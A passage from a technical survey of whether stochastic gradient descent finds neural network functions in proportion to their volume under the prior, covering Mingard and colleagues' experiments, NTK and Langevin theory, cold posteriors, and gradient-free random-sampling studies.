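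The NTK, the idealization of gradient descent with infinitesimal steps, matched SGD less well than random sampling with the Gaussian process did. Functions that accounted for 34.2 percent of SGD's probability never appeared in ten million NTK draws, although SGD found every function that the NTK found. The researchers called this surprising and suspected that the infinitesimal step size was the cause. The result makes it harder to explain the match between SGD and random sampling by treating SGD as approximately the NTK.

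### Why basins might follow volumes

Mingard and colleagues picture the loss as a landscape and argue that the sizes of basins of attraction should track the volumes when the volumes differ enormously. Suppose one function's region is 10²⁰ times as large as another's. For SGD to reach both equally often, the slopes would have to steer starting points toward the smaller region strongly enough to cancel that factor. The researchers think this is unlikely and note that physicists and chemists who study energy landscapes share the intuition.

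They also consider an argument from statistical mechanics. If you add a little random noise to each step of gradient descent and let it run long enough, the weights settle into a distribution that you can read as a Bayesian posterior. But the noise in SGD is stronger in some directions than in others, so SGD doesn't settle into exactly this distribution. Settling might also take too long to be practical, and most of the experiments stopped at the first pass with zero training errors.

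For this reason they prefer an analogy with an effect in evolution that Steffen Schaper and Ard Louis called the "arrival of the frequent" in 2014. An RNA molecule is a sequence of chemical letters that folds into a shape, and some shapes result from far more sequences than others. Evolution can only select among shapes that mutation has already produced, and mutation tends to produce the common ones first. The probability that evolution reaches a shape is therefore roughly proportional to the share of random sequences that fold into it. Naturally occurring RNA shows this pattern. The argument does not require the process to reach equilibrium, so it suits training that stops as soon as it succeeds.

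The analogy is incomplete because mutations occur without regard to whether they help, while the direction of a gradient step depends on the training data. It is unsurprising that random changes find large targets first. The RNA results can't settle whether using the data to set the direction changes which solutions the search finds, which is the question at issue. Mingard and colleagues themselves say the analogy needs further exploration.

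A run that starts inside a region will usually stay there, but this doesn't prove that large regions have large basins. If random weights practically never fit 10,000 images, then practically no run starts inside any of these regions. Nearly all of every basin then lies outside the region it leads to, and the size of a region alone doesn't determine the size of its basin.

The landscape argument is also too coarse to explain the main result. It might explain why SGD avoids functions whose probability is 10⁻³⁰, but the functions in the main comparison range only from common ones to those that appear a few times in a million runs. Many differ in probability by less than a factor of ten, and under the landscape argument SGD could reorder these freely. Yet the frequencies usually agreed within a factor of ten. The researchers call the close correlation within this small subset striking, and something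 other than enormous differences in volume has to account for it.

If the argument is right that the match depends on large differences in volume, the match should weaken when those differences shrink. To test this, the researchers replaced 20 percent of the training labels with random ones. About half of the random labels were right by chance, so roughly one training label in ten was wrong. Fitting these labels requires more complicated functions, and the calculated posterior was much less concentrated on functions with few mistakes.

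The match was much weaker when some labels were random. In 100,000 samples on 50 test images, the functions both methods found accounted for 99.3 percent of the Gaussian process posterior but only 24.3 percent of SGD's probability, so about three-quarters of SGD's runs reached functions the Gaussian process did not find. SGD's mean error was 13.4 percent, compared with 5.80 percent for the Gaussian process. Without random labels, SGD had done slightly better than the Gaussian process on the same images, with a mean error of 2.64 percent against 3.22 percent.

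This is what Mingard and colleagues would expect, and they take it as support for their explanation. But it also limits the volume hypothesis considerably. With moderate label noise, SGD and the posterior differ even in average accuracy, so the hypothesis can't explain SGD's performance here either. We can't work out from the argument how much bias is enough, so we have to run the comparison to find out. In their discussion, Mingard and colleagues suggest that the optimizer may matter more on tasks where errors are more common.

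Part of the gap may come from the stopping rule. A network that has only just fit a wrong label may have an output barely on the required side of zero, while the Gaussian process's output must be close to the target. Longer training would help separate this effect from a real bias of SGD, but the paper reports longer runs only for clean labels.

### A few hard images

The close agreement between hundreds of functions may have a much simpler explanation. In an appendix, Mingard and colleagues found that the network's error rates on individual test images varied by many orders of magnitude, with a small number of hard images accounting for most of the mistakes. They also found that mistakes on different images were nearly independent, so getting one hard image wrong barely changed the network's chance of getting another wrong.

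If mistakes are independent, and pᵢ is the probability of misclassifying image i, the probability of a function is a product:

P(f|S) ≈ (product of pᵢ over the images f gets wrong) × (product of 1 − pᵢ over the images f gets right)

The researchers calculated this product for the functions in their samples, and it predicted the measured probabilities well for both SGD and the Gaussian process. The rates for the hardest images were also similar under the two methods, which they say helps explain the correlation between function probabilities.

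The finding has a larger consequence than the paper suggests, though this is an inference from the finding and not a reported result. Suppose that only three images are ever misclassified, each independently of the others. Random sampling gets them wrong with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05, and SGD with probabilities 0.65, 0.25 and 0.07. There are eight possible functions. Under random sampling, the most common has a probability of 0.456 and the rarest 0.004, a ratio of more than 100. The SGD probability of each function is within a factor of two of its sampling probability. A plot of the two sets of probabilities would show eight points close to the diagonal, but all eight follow from the similarity of just three pairs of error rates.

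Ten such images would give 1,024 functions, more than the 913 that the two samples shared. The main experiment may therefore contain about a dozen independent pieces of evidence instead of hundreds. They would show that SGD and the Gaussian process tend to misclassify the same few digits, at similar rates. That is useful to know, but any two good classifiers would probably agree to some extent, because a sloppy 4 that looks like a 9 is hard for any classifier to label correctly.

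The NTK matches SGD less closely, which suggests that such agreement is not automatic. A comparison with unrelated methods, such as copying the label of the most similar training image, would have made the evidence easier to weigh.

Larger test sets would help, but Mingard and colleagues estimate that doubling the test set roughly squares the number of training runs needed, so 200 images would take about 10¹² runs. They tried a second set of 100 digits and again found close agreement. For larger sets, they propose multiplying probabilities from small sets, which works only if mistakes remain independent.

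Independence would fail if networks could learn different rules. In the example with colored shapes, a network that uses shape and one that uses color disagree on every image with swapped colors, so their mistakes on those images occur together. Networks can't split this way on test digits that resemble the training digits. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether SGD and random sampling would lead to the same rule when several fit the data, and this matters most for predicting behavior in new situations.

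### The discussion on LessWrong

Joar Skalse, one of the paper's four authors, introduced this line of work to AI safety researchers in a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong, *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian*. He argued that researchers need to understand the inductive bias of neural networks to predict how future AI systems will behave in new situations. Several objections in the long discussion that followed bear on the experiment.

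One reader asked why a claim about functions should involve test data. Skalse replied that the test images only serve to sort functions into a finite number of groups, so that one can count them. The same reader objected that many plots showed large departures from equality and that the paper gave no statistical measure of fit. A correlation would show that the architecture contributes to the inductive bias but would not rule out a contribution from SGD.

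This reader later accepted the main claim after a rough calculation. Functions with a posterior probability above about 10⁻¹⁰ typically have a test error of around 5 percent. SGD usually ends at functions above that threshold, and its test error is also around 5 percent. The posterior therefore seems to account for most of SGD's accuracy, though training may contribute a little. The calculation is sensible and supports the claim that the prior explains generalization. But it uses only average errors, so it provides little evidence about whether SGD finds individual functions at the predicted rates.

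Another objection was that if training stops when it reaches zero errors, the weights end up at the edge of the region that fits the data, while random sampling can land anywhere inside it. But with millions of dimensions, most of a region's volume lies close to its boundary, so the difference may not matter. Skalse added that further training, which should move the weights deeper into the region, had made little difference to the probabilities. The paper reports that with cross-entropy loss, further training brought the probabilities somewhat closer to the posterior.

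Some readers doubted that the match could be exact or would last. One argued that random sampling wouldn't produce double descent, in which test error can rise and then fall again as networks grow. Another wondered whether gradient descent would look less like random search the longer it ran. When asked again later, this reader called random search a good first approximation but was still unsure how much the second-order effects matter. Both objections are compatible with the claim that the prior supplies most of the bias, which is the strongest claim Skalse defended.

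Skalse also conceded that the match requires a suitable initialization distribution. If every weight starts at exactly zero, the distribution contains only one network, and SGD will not behave like sampling from it. A reader had complained that the word "Bayesian" suggested something grander than the finding, and Skalse agreed that it might mislead a little. His post links to a summary under the title "Neural Networks Are Fundamentally Bayesian", but an archived copy is titled *Neural networks are fundamentally (almost) Bayesian*.

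A later review on the page of *Why Neural Networks Generalise, and Why They Are (Kind of) Bayesian* called the research the most important work on understanding neural networks at the time. The reviewer proposed that, when many solutions are equally good, optimization in general can be modeled as drawing from the distribution of starting weights after discarding those that aren't optimal. According to the review, the data show that SGD finds weights roughly in proportion to their density in the initialization distribution. But Mingard and colleagues compared only the labels that networks gave to test images, so their data don't test this stronger claim about weights.

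## Infinitely wide networks and Monte Carlo sampling of finite ones

For linear models, the stronger claim about weights is a theorem. Alexander Matthews, Jiri Hron, Richard Turner and Zoubin Ghahramani presented it at the 2017 workshop Advances in Approximate Bayesian Inference under the name "sample-then-optimize". *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) states that when a linear model has more weights than data points and the labels contain no noise, drawing initial weights from the prior and running gradient descent to convergence is equivalent to sampling from the posterior.

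### The exact case

A linear model computes f(x) = φ(x)·w, where φ(x) is a fixed list of features of the input and w is the list of weights. The model fits the training data when Φw = y, where each row of the matrix Φ holds the features of one training input and the vector y holds the labels. With more weights than examples, the solutions form a flat surface in weight space, such as a line or a plane.

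Gradient descent on the squared error repeats the step

w ← w − ηΦᵀ(Φw − y)

Every step is a combination of the rows of Φ, and these are all perpendicular to the surface of solutions. The weights therefore never move parallel to the surface, and they end at the solution closest to the starting point w₀:

w∞ = w₀ − Φᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹(Φw₀ − y)

This is the projection of w₀ onto the solutions. Suppose the starting weights are independent Gaussians with mean zero and equal variance. This distribution is the same in every direction, so the parts of w₀ perpendicular and parallel to the surface are independent. The data determine the perpendicular part but carry no information about the parallel part, so the parallel part's posterior is the same as its prior. Gradient descent also sets the perpendicular part to the value the data require and leaves the parallel part unchanged, so its endpoints are exact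 posterior samples.

Suppose two weights have standard Gaussian priors and must sum to 2. If they start at (1.4, −0.6), their sum is 0.8. The gradient is the same for both weights, so gradient descent adds 0.6 to each and stops at (2, 0). In general, a start (a, b) ends at w₁ = 1 + (a − b)/2. When a and b are drawn from the priors, this has mean 1 and variance ½. Conditioning the priors on a sum of 2 gives w₁ the same mean and variance.

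The order of the training examples doesn't affect the final weights here. The gradient on a random batch is also a combination of the rows of Φ, so if SGD converges to zero loss, it ends at the same projection of the starting weights.

The match fails if the starting weights vary more in some directions than in others and the step sizes aren't scaled in proportion to those variances. Suppose w₁ starts with variance 4 and w₂ with variance 1. Conditioning on a sum of 2 now gives w₁ a mean of 1.6, because the more variable weight probably contributed more, and a variance of 0.8. Gradient descent still moves both weights equally, so w₁ ends with a mean of 1 and a variance of 1.25. To restore the match, w₁ would have to move four times as fast as w₂.

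Gaussian weights are necessary too. If both initial weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and the constraint is w₁ + w₂ = 1, w₁ is never negative in the posterior, because w₂ would have to exceed 1. But gradient descent from (−1, 1) ends at (−0.5, 1.5).

When the labels are noisy, a posterior sample also requires adding random noise to the targets and penalizing the weights for moving away from their random start. *Sampling-based inference for large linear models, with application to linearised Laplace* (2022) uses a loss of this kind to sample from linear models too large for exact formulas, but ordinary neural network training includes neither the noise nor the penalty.

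### Infinite width

A neural network is not linear in its weights, but Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, showed that a very wide one is nearly linear over the small distance its weights travel in training:

f(x, θ) ≈ f(x, θ₀) + ∇f(x, θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is a linear model whose features are the gradients at the start of training. For squared loss and a small enough step size, they proved that the difference between the trained network and this model shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the width.

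Two kernels, which measure similarity between inputs, determine what happens in the limit. The NNGP kernel K(x, x′) is the covariance between the outputs for x and x′ when the weights are random. The NTK is Θ(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), and it measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output for x. Write X for the training inputs, Y for their labels and f₀ for the untrained network. Training to convergence gives

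f∞(x) = f₀(x) − A_Θ(x)(f₀(X) − Y), where A_Θ(x) = Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹

Gradient descent removes the initial errors f₀(X) − Y on the training inputs, and A_Θ(x) determines how much each correction changes the output for a new input x. Since f₀ is Gaussian with covariance K, f∞ is Gaussian as well. With A_K(x) = K(x,X) K(X,X)⁻¹, the two distributions are:

| | Mean at x | Covariance between x and x′ |
|---|---|---|
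| NNGP posterior | A_K(x) Y | K(x,x′) − A_K(x) K(X,x′) |
| Gradient descent on all layers | A_Θ(x) Y | K(x,x′) + A_Θ(x) K(X,X) A_Θ(x′)ᵀ − A_Θ(x) K(X,x′) − K(x,X) A_Θ(x′)ᵀ |

If Θ is a multiple of K, then A_Θ equals A_K and the second row reduces to the first. Lee and colleagues give the example of a network whose units pass their inputs on unchanged and have no constant terms. In general, Θ is not a multiple of K, and the second row is not the posterior of any probabilistic model.

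A small example with invented numbers has one training input, with label 1, and one test input. Both inputs have K(x,x) = 1 and Θ(x,x) = 2, and between them K is 0.5 and Θ is 0.6. The posterior for the test output has mean 0.5 and variance 0.75, so the output is positive with probability 72 percent. After gradient descent, the mean is 0.3, the variance is 0.79 and the probability is 63 percent. The Bayesian sampling hypothesis is wrong here, but it would easily count as a first-order approximation. Over many test images the differences can add up, as they did between the NTK and the NNGP on the digit task.

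Lee and colleagues compared the formulas with 100 trained networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 tanh units. They trained the networks on 128 images and recorded the outputs for blends of two training images from different classes. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the gradient descent formula throughout training. The NNGP posterior was similar but noticeably different.

Training only the last layer does give the posterior. Because the hidden layers are frozen, the network is exactly linear in the trained weights, and its features are the last hidden layer's activations. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel of those features is K. This corresponds to the two-weight example with equal variances. Training all layers resembles the example with unequal variances, because the gradient steps scale directions differently than the random initialization does.

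He, Lakshminarayanan and Teh (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Ensembles via the Neural Tangent Kernel*, traced the mismatch to missing randomness in the starting function. The NTK is K plus a contribution from the weights before the last layer, but the covariance of the untrained network is only K. They supplied the difference by adding a random function that stays fixed during training:

δ(x) = ∇f(x, θ₀)·θ*

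Here θ* is a fresh random draw of the weights with the last layer set to zero. The starting function f₀ + δ then has covariance Θ. After training, the outputs have the same mean as before, A_Θ(x) Y, and covariance Θ(x,x′) − A_Θ(x) Θ(X,x′), which is the posterior of a Gaussian process with prior kernel Θ. In the example above, the variance rises from 0.79 to 1.82. He et al. proved that in this limit their networks always make more cautious predictions than ordinary ones.

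The correction doesn't support the hypothesis, which concerns the posterior from the network's own random weights, with kernel K. According to He and colleagues, deep ensembles, which are sets of networks trained separately from different random weights, have no posterior interpretation even at infinite width. This casts doubt on the common shortcut of using them to approximate Bayesian posteriors, as *Looking at the posterior* (2022) does.

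But failing to match the posterior is not evidence of path dependence. The formula for f∞ depends only on the starting function, the data and a fixed kernel, not on the order of the batches or the network's state halfway through training. In this limit the inductive bias has a closed form, which Hebbar and Hubinger associate with low path dependence, but it isn't the bias that the Bayesian sampling hypothesis proposes.

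### Feature learning

In the infinite-width limit, the hidden layers learn nothing. Lee and colleagues point out that training changes each weight and hidden activation by a vanishing amount, but their combined effect on the output stays finite. This follows from the standard scaling, which divides the sum over n hidden units by √n. If the sum is divided by n instead, the weights must move further to change the output, and the hidden layers adapt.

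Feature learning can greatly reduce test error. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025), an Oxford team that includes Mingard and Louis, measured this effect as the NTK's test error minus the trained network's, using the same training set for both. One task used staircase functions such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, where each term multiplies the previous one by a new input. Another used functions that depend on only a few directions in the input space. On both, the network's error fell orders of magnitude below the NTK's once the training set exceeded about 1,000 examples. On CIFAR-10, the NTK did about as well as a wide residual network until the training set reached about 10,000 images.

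The close match between SGD and the Gaussian process on 10,000 digits may therefore arise because learned features matter little for that task. On staircase functions, a Gaussian process whose kernel does not depend on the data could not approximate SGD as closely.

However, more feature learning does not mean better generalization. Göring and colleagues trained networks on true labels and on shuffled ones, and measured how far each network's kernel moved from its initial value. For a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the kernel moved about as far for both. On staircase functions, it moved more with true labels once there were about 3,000 examples. Multiplying the network's output by 100 removed that difference but, they report, had little effect on test error. Two other families of measures, one based on the last hidden layer and the other on how many features share each hidden dimension,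 also didn't track test error reliably. We therefore can't use the amount of change in the hidden layers to determine whether SGD adds a useful bias of its own.

A gap between a network and its NTK isn't evidence against the hypothesis either, because random sampling also learns features when the network is finite. Suppose a network multiplies its input by b in a hidden unit and then by a, and the data require ab = 2. In random Gaussian draws, b is often close to zero, but in the draws that fit the data it almost never is, because a would have to be huge. Conditioning on the data therefore changes the distribution of b without any training. When thousands of units contribute to the output, each one needs to change only slightly, and the effect vanishes in the infinite-width limit.

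The infinite-width limit therefore removes feature learning from both the trained network and the posterior. To find out whether gradient descent and posterior sampling produce the same features, researchers need samples from the posterior of a finite network.

### Langevin dynamics

Guess and Check is too slow for networks of practical size, but a small change to gradient descent turns it into a sampler. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to every step:

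θ ← θ − η∇L(θ) + √(2ηT) ξ

Here ξ is a fresh standard Gaussian number for each weight, and T is a temperature. If the steps are small and the process runs long enough, the probability of finding the weights near θ becomes proportional to exp(−L(θ)/T). If L is the negative log-probability of the labels, summed over the training set, plus the negative logarithm of the prior, then at T = 1 the samples come from the Bayesian posterior.

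The temperature, T, controls the balance between volume and fit. Suppose one region of weight space is 1,000 times as large as another, but its networks give one training label a probability of only 0.01, while those in the smaller region get every label right with near certainty. At T = 1, the poorly fitted label reduces the larger region's advantage by a factor of 100, so the sampler still spends ten times as long there. At T = 0.1, the reduction is a factor of 100¹⁰, or 10²⁰, and the sampler almost never visits the larger region.

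SGD also takes noisy gradient steps, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) estimates the scale of this noise as ηN/B for step size η, N training examples and batch size B. SGD would be Langevin dynamics at a temperature proportional to this scale if the noise were equally strong in every direction and constant throughout weight space, but real gradient noise varies with both direction and position.

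Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out the consequence for SGD with a constant step size near a minimum. They assumed Gaussian noise of constant strength, small steps and a bowl-shaped loss. In a direction where the average loss has curvature a and the gradient of a single example has variance c, the weights settle into a Gaussian distribution with variance

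ηc / (2Ba)

(This simple form holds when the noise and the curvature have the same principal directions.) The posterior variance in that direction is 1/(Na). The two variances are equal only if c = 2B/(ηN). Plain SGD uses one step size and one batch size for all weights, so it can match the posterior in every direction only if c is the same in all of them. If two directions have equal curvature but one has 100 times the noise variance, the posterior is equally wide in both, while SGD's variance is 100 times larger in the noisier one. Mandt and colleagues choose the step size that brings the two distributions as close as possible, or rescale the steps separately in each direction.

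Mandt and colleagues' theory describes how SGD moves around one minimum, whereas the Bayesian sampling hypothesis concerns which function SGD reaches. They say that their assumptions often fail during the early search and that it is hard to say anything general about that phase. Another obstacle is the time SGD would need to visit different minima in proportion to their volume. It must cross the barriers between them, and the waiting time typically grows exponentially with a barrier's height.

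The two Bayesian accounts of training are also in tension. Gradient descent on a linear model gives posterior samples because the final weights keep part of their random initialization, whereas Langevin dynamics does so because the initialization eventually stops mattering. In Langevin dynamics, the prior enters only through the penalty in the loss. If SGD without such a penalty reached equilibrium, its results would not depend on the initialization distribution.

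Smith and Le's experiments do show that the noise affects accuracy. When they trained a network with 800 hidden units on 1,000 digits, test accuracy was highest at an intermediate batch size. The best batch size grew in proportion to the step size over two orders of magnitude, as the formula for the noise scale predicts. Like the batch-size differences that Mingard and colleagues found, this is an effect of training. The difference in accuracy between small and full batches shrank considerably when Smith and Le penalized large weights.

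### Cold posteriors

Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, used Langevin dynamics with momentum to sample the weights of two realistic networks. The first was ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. They ran the sampler for 1,500 passes through the data, saved a network every 50 passes after the first 150, and averaged the predictions of the 27 saved networks. The second was a convolutional network combined with an LSTM, trained to classify film reviews on 20,000 examples. For this one they averaged the predictions of seven samples from 500 passes.

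On both tasks, the posterior at T = 1 predicted worse than a single network trained with SGD, which reached 92.22 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Averaging usually improves predictions, so individual posterior samples were probably even worse. Lowering the temperature helped a great deal, which Wenzel and colleagues called the cold posterior effect. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was much better at temperatures below 0.1, and even at 0.0001 the averaged networks outperformed both the T = 1 posterior and a single SGD network. On film reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. A temperature of 0.1 is equivalent to counting every training example ten times and raising the prior to the tenth power.

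If the posterior at T = 1 were the one in the Bayesian sampling hypothesis, this would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. But there are several reasons to think the two posteriors differ, and one reason to doubt the sampler.

The sampler uses gradients from small batches and omits a correction for the errors that finite steps introduce. A commentary on a Columbia University statistics blog, *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), objected that readers could not tell whether the problem came from the Bayes posterior or from Langevin sampling. Wenzel and colleagues had checked the simulation with two diagnostics borrowed from molecular dynamics and compared it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which includes the correction. HMC treats the weights as the position of a particle that rolls over the loss surface after a random initial push. After many small steps,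 it accepts or rejects the new position with a probability that corrects for the accumulated numerical error. The two samplers agreed closely, but the comparison covered only networks of one to three layers with ten units each, trained on synthetic data for which T = 1 was optimal by construction.

HMC takes an enormous amount of computation on a network the size of ResNet-20, but *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) applied it to modern networks and attributed the cold posterior effect largely to data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues had randomly flipped and shifted the CIFAR-10 images during sampling, so the sampler used many versions of each picture, but the formula for the posterior counted only one. A low temperature partly compensates by giving the data more weight. Wenzel and colleagues mention an earlier group that counted its data five times for roughly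 this reason.

Augmentation plausibly explains why cooling helped on the images, but not why it helped on the film reviews, because that network used neither augmentation nor the other common techniques that interfere with the likelihood. Wenzel and colleagues also tested a modified ResNet without those techniques and still saw the effect, though they called the experiment slightly inconclusive.

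Adlam, Snoek and Smith (2020), in *Cold Posteriors and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, offer another explanation. They argue that the usual priors assume far more random error in the labels than benchmarks such as MNIST and CIFAR contain. Cooling the posterior then expresses the reasonable belief that the labels are nearly always right. They show that, for Gaussian process regression, sampling at any positive temperature is equivalent to ordinary Bayesian inference with a modified prior, but no exact equivalence holds for classification.

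This explanation matters for the hypothesis because P_B(f|S) allows no training errors. In the example with two regions, the larger region has a wrong label but still gets ten times as much probability as the smaller one under the posterior at T = 1, whereas P_B(f|S) excludes it. P_B(f|S) is therefore more like a cold posterior in how it treats errors. But cooling also narrows the prior and favors networks that are confident in the correct labels, while P_B(f|S) leaves the prior unchanged and doesn't depend on confidence. So neither a good result at low temperature nor a bad result at T = 1 settles whether the hypothesis is true.

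The prior is also different. Wenzel and colleagues gave every weight a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A common initialization for ReLU networks, from Kaiming He and colleagues, uses a standard deviation of √(2/k) for a unit with k inputs. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels in 64 channels has 576 inputs, so its weights would start with a standard deviation of about 0.06, which is 17 times smaller. In a ResNet, batch normalization cancels much of this difference by rescaling the signals between layers.

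Random networks from the standard Gaussian prior assigned most CIFAR-10 images to the same few classes. Wenzel and colleagues considered this a sign of a poor prior, but a prior with He's scaling gave similar results. They also tried Gaussian priors with a wide range of variances, and a temperature well below 1 worked best for all of them. Low temperatures might therefore still have worked best if they had used the initialization distribution as the prior.

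The SGD baselines had advantages too. The one for CIFAR-10 followed a recipe that others had tuned for test accuracy, with a penalty on large weights and scheduled reductions in step size. The one for film reviews overfitted, so the researchers reported the best test accuracy it reached after any pass through the data. Both therefore differed from a network simply trained from random weights until it first fit the data.

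In one experiment, they tested whether SGD needs its usual starting point. They trained ResNet-20 with SGD, switched to the Langevin sampler for 500 passes, and then switched back. Accuracy, the only thing they compared, returned to the level of ordinary SGD, so starting from the sampler's weights did it no lasting harm.

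## Drawing random weights until the data fit

Langevin sampling leaves doubts about the temperature, the prior and the sampler. Guess and Check, which draws random weights until the network fits the training data, avoids these doubts but is slow. A classifier that guesses randomly between two labels gets all 16 training examples right once in 65,536 tries on average, and all 32 once in 4.3 billion. Networks with random weights can do better or worse than these rates.

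Between 2023 and 2026, four groups used Guess and Check, or methods that imitate it on larger problems, to test whether random weights that fit the data generalize as well as trained ones. Their results conflict. All four compared test accuracy rather than the probability of each function, so their experiments test the volume hypothesis directly but the Bayesian sampling hypothesis only indirectly.

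### Search without gradients

In *Loss Landscapes are all you need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) first showed that bad solutions exist by training small networks on 11 training points with a "poisoned" loss, which rewarded the networks for misclassifying five test points. SGD found weights that fit all the training points and failed on the test points. With the ordinary loss, SGD doesn't end up at such weights, although nothing prevents it from reaching them.

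They explained this with the volume hypothesis. If good solutions fill most of the space, almost any method that reaches zero training error should generalize, whether or not it uses gradients. So they tried Guess and Check and two other methods that don't use gradients. Pattern Search changes individual weights by a set amount and keeps the changes that lower the loss. Random Greedy adds random noise to the weights and keeps the result if the loss falls.

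Chiang and colleagues ran Pattern Search and Random Greedy on tasks with ten classes and 100 to 1,000 training examples, and on tasks with five examples per class. Guess and Check was feasible only on a much smaller problem, with two classes of MNIST digits and 16 training images. They report that the gradient-free methods reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's in these small-data settings, and they concluded that the tendency to generalize does not depend strongly on the optimizer.

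Pattern Search and Random Greedy provide weaker evidence about volume than Guess and Check does, because both move downhill from a random start. When the noise is small, the changes that Random Greedy keeps average out to a step against the gradient, as in gradient descent, though each change also includes a lot of movement in other directions. If Random Greedy and SGD generalize equally well, the reason may be a bias they share. Guess and Check doesn't move step by step from a starting point, so only comparing it with SGD isolates the effect of volume.

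In a network of ReLUs, doubling the weights of one layer doubles the output. This lowers the loss on examples the network classifies correctly without changing any prediction, so we can't use the raw loss to judge which of two fitting networks separates the classes better. Chiang and colleagues therefore divided each network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of a layer's squared weights) and used this to calculate a normalized loss. They then sorted the networks into bins by normalized loss and compared SGD with Guess and Check within each bin.

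In slides for a talk on the paper, Chiang acknowledged that without the bins SGD "would perform much much better". So the paper found that trained and random networks generalize about equally well when they have equal normalized loss. That comparison leaves out whatever leads SGD to low normalized losses, which could be a large part of its advantage.

### The starting weights

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) repeated the comparison and traced much of the apparent match to the initialization distribution. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, and 16 MNIST images of zeros and sevens. For each method, they collected 2,000 networks that classified every training image correctly.

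Chiang and colleagues had drawn every weight uniformly from −1 to 1. With this distribution, the average test accuracy was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for Guess and Check. Peleg and Hein then switched to Kaiming initialization, which gives smaller weights to units with more inputs. SGD's average rose to 96.3 percent, while Guess and Check's barely changed.

The size of the network's outputs explains this. Suppose the correct class is ahead by 20 when SGD first gets a training image right. The loss on that image is log(1 + e⁻²⁰), or about 2 × 10⁻⁹, and the gradient is just as small. If the correct class is ahead by only 0.5, the gradient is almost 200 million times larger. Starting weights between −1 and 1 produce large outputs, so SGD practically stops once it has the labels right, even if the training images lie close to the boundary between the classes. With smaller starting weights,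 SGD keeps pushing the boundary away from the training images.

None of this affects Guess and Check, because it checks only the labels. Rescaling a layer's weights doesn't change the predicted labels, so drawing weights from −0.2 to 0.2 gives the same posterior as drawing them from −1 to 1. But SGD did considerably better when initialized from the narrower range. This counts against the Bayesian sampling hypothesis more directly than the difference in accuracy does, because if two initialization distributions have the same P_B(f|S) but different P_SGD(f|S), the hypothesis can be exactly true for at most one of them.

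Longer training does not seem to fully explain the gap. Peleg and Hein trained for 60 passes, whereas Mingard and colleagues usually stopped at the first pass without errors. But Peleg and Hein also looked at networks after a single pass, which is only eight steps with 16 images and batches of two. These networks had normalized losses similar to those from Guess and Check, yet were already more accurate within the same bin.

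Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already classified all the training data correctly, but further training improved the test accuracy of almost all of them, and the results looked no different from those of ordinary runs. At least with cross-entropy loss, SGD can therefore start at one function that fits the data and end at another, so the first function's basin may be much smaller than its volume.

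### Width and depth

Chiang and colleagues also reported that the accuracy of Guess and Check within a bin rose with width, and took this to mean that wider networks have a larger share of good solutions. Peleg and Hein attribute the rise to the normalization. A layer that passes its inputs on unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 2 with four units and 10 with 100 units, although it stretches nothing in either case. Dividing by the norm therefore makes the wider network's output five times smaller than the narrower one's, which moves the network to a different bin.

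Peleg and Hein instead divided by the steepest slope of the network's output with respect to its input, measured at the training and test images. The result is roughly a lower bound on an image's distance from the class boundary. With this normalization the trend reversed, and the accuracy of Guess and Check within a bin fell as the networks grew wider. Because the conclusion depended on the normalization, they based their main claims on average accuracy, which doesn't require normalization.

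Their larger experiments covered LeNet, a fully connected network and a small ResNet, with up to 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. For each training set size, they collected 100 fitting networks per method and repeated this with four different subsets of images. Widening the networks improved SGD throughout but made almost no difference to Guess and Check, apart from a slight gain for LeNet on CIFAR-10. It also didn't change the chance that a random draw fits the data.

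Adding layers, by contrast, lowered the accuracy of Guess and Check, while the accuracy of SGD either fell or stayed level. Because both methods responded similarly to added depth, Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture, whereas they attribute the gain from width to SGD. They limit the claim about depth to very small training sets.

The result for width is a serious problem for the volume hypothesis, which is supposed to explain why networks with far too many weights generalize. Random sampling explains why adding width does no harm in these experiments, but not why it helps.

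Even the narrowest LeNet has weights that generalize well. SGD found such weights when Peleg and Hein trained the network on 400 images, all of which it fit, but never when they used only a few dozen. They ask whether a different optimizer could find them with so few images. If so, the need for wide networks might be partly due to SGD.

### Entropy in weight space

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) got nearly the opposite result in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*. In physics, the entropy of a state is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that produce it. Yang and colleagues treated the weights as the arrangement, and the training loss and test score as the state, so the entropy measures how much of weight space has a given training loss and test score.

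The researchers estimated the volume of each combination of loss and score with molecular dynamics, a technique for simulating the motion of atoms. The weights serve as the atoms' positions, the training loss serves as the energy, and its gradient provides the forces. The simulation moves across the whole range of losses and scores instead of settling into the nearest low point as gradient descent would, and the researchers calculate the volumes from its movements.

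Across four tasks, networks drawn at random from those with the same low training loss generally scored better on test data than networks trained with SGD. With 250 MNIST training images, a typical randomly drawn network got about 76 percent of test images right, compared with 68 percent for SGD. *npj Artificial Intelligence* published the final version of the paper in April 2026.

*Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) had earlier found the same advantage on a small task, separating points that lie on spirals. Test accuracy at equilibrium rose with the number of layers in that study, whereas adding layers hurt random sampling in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

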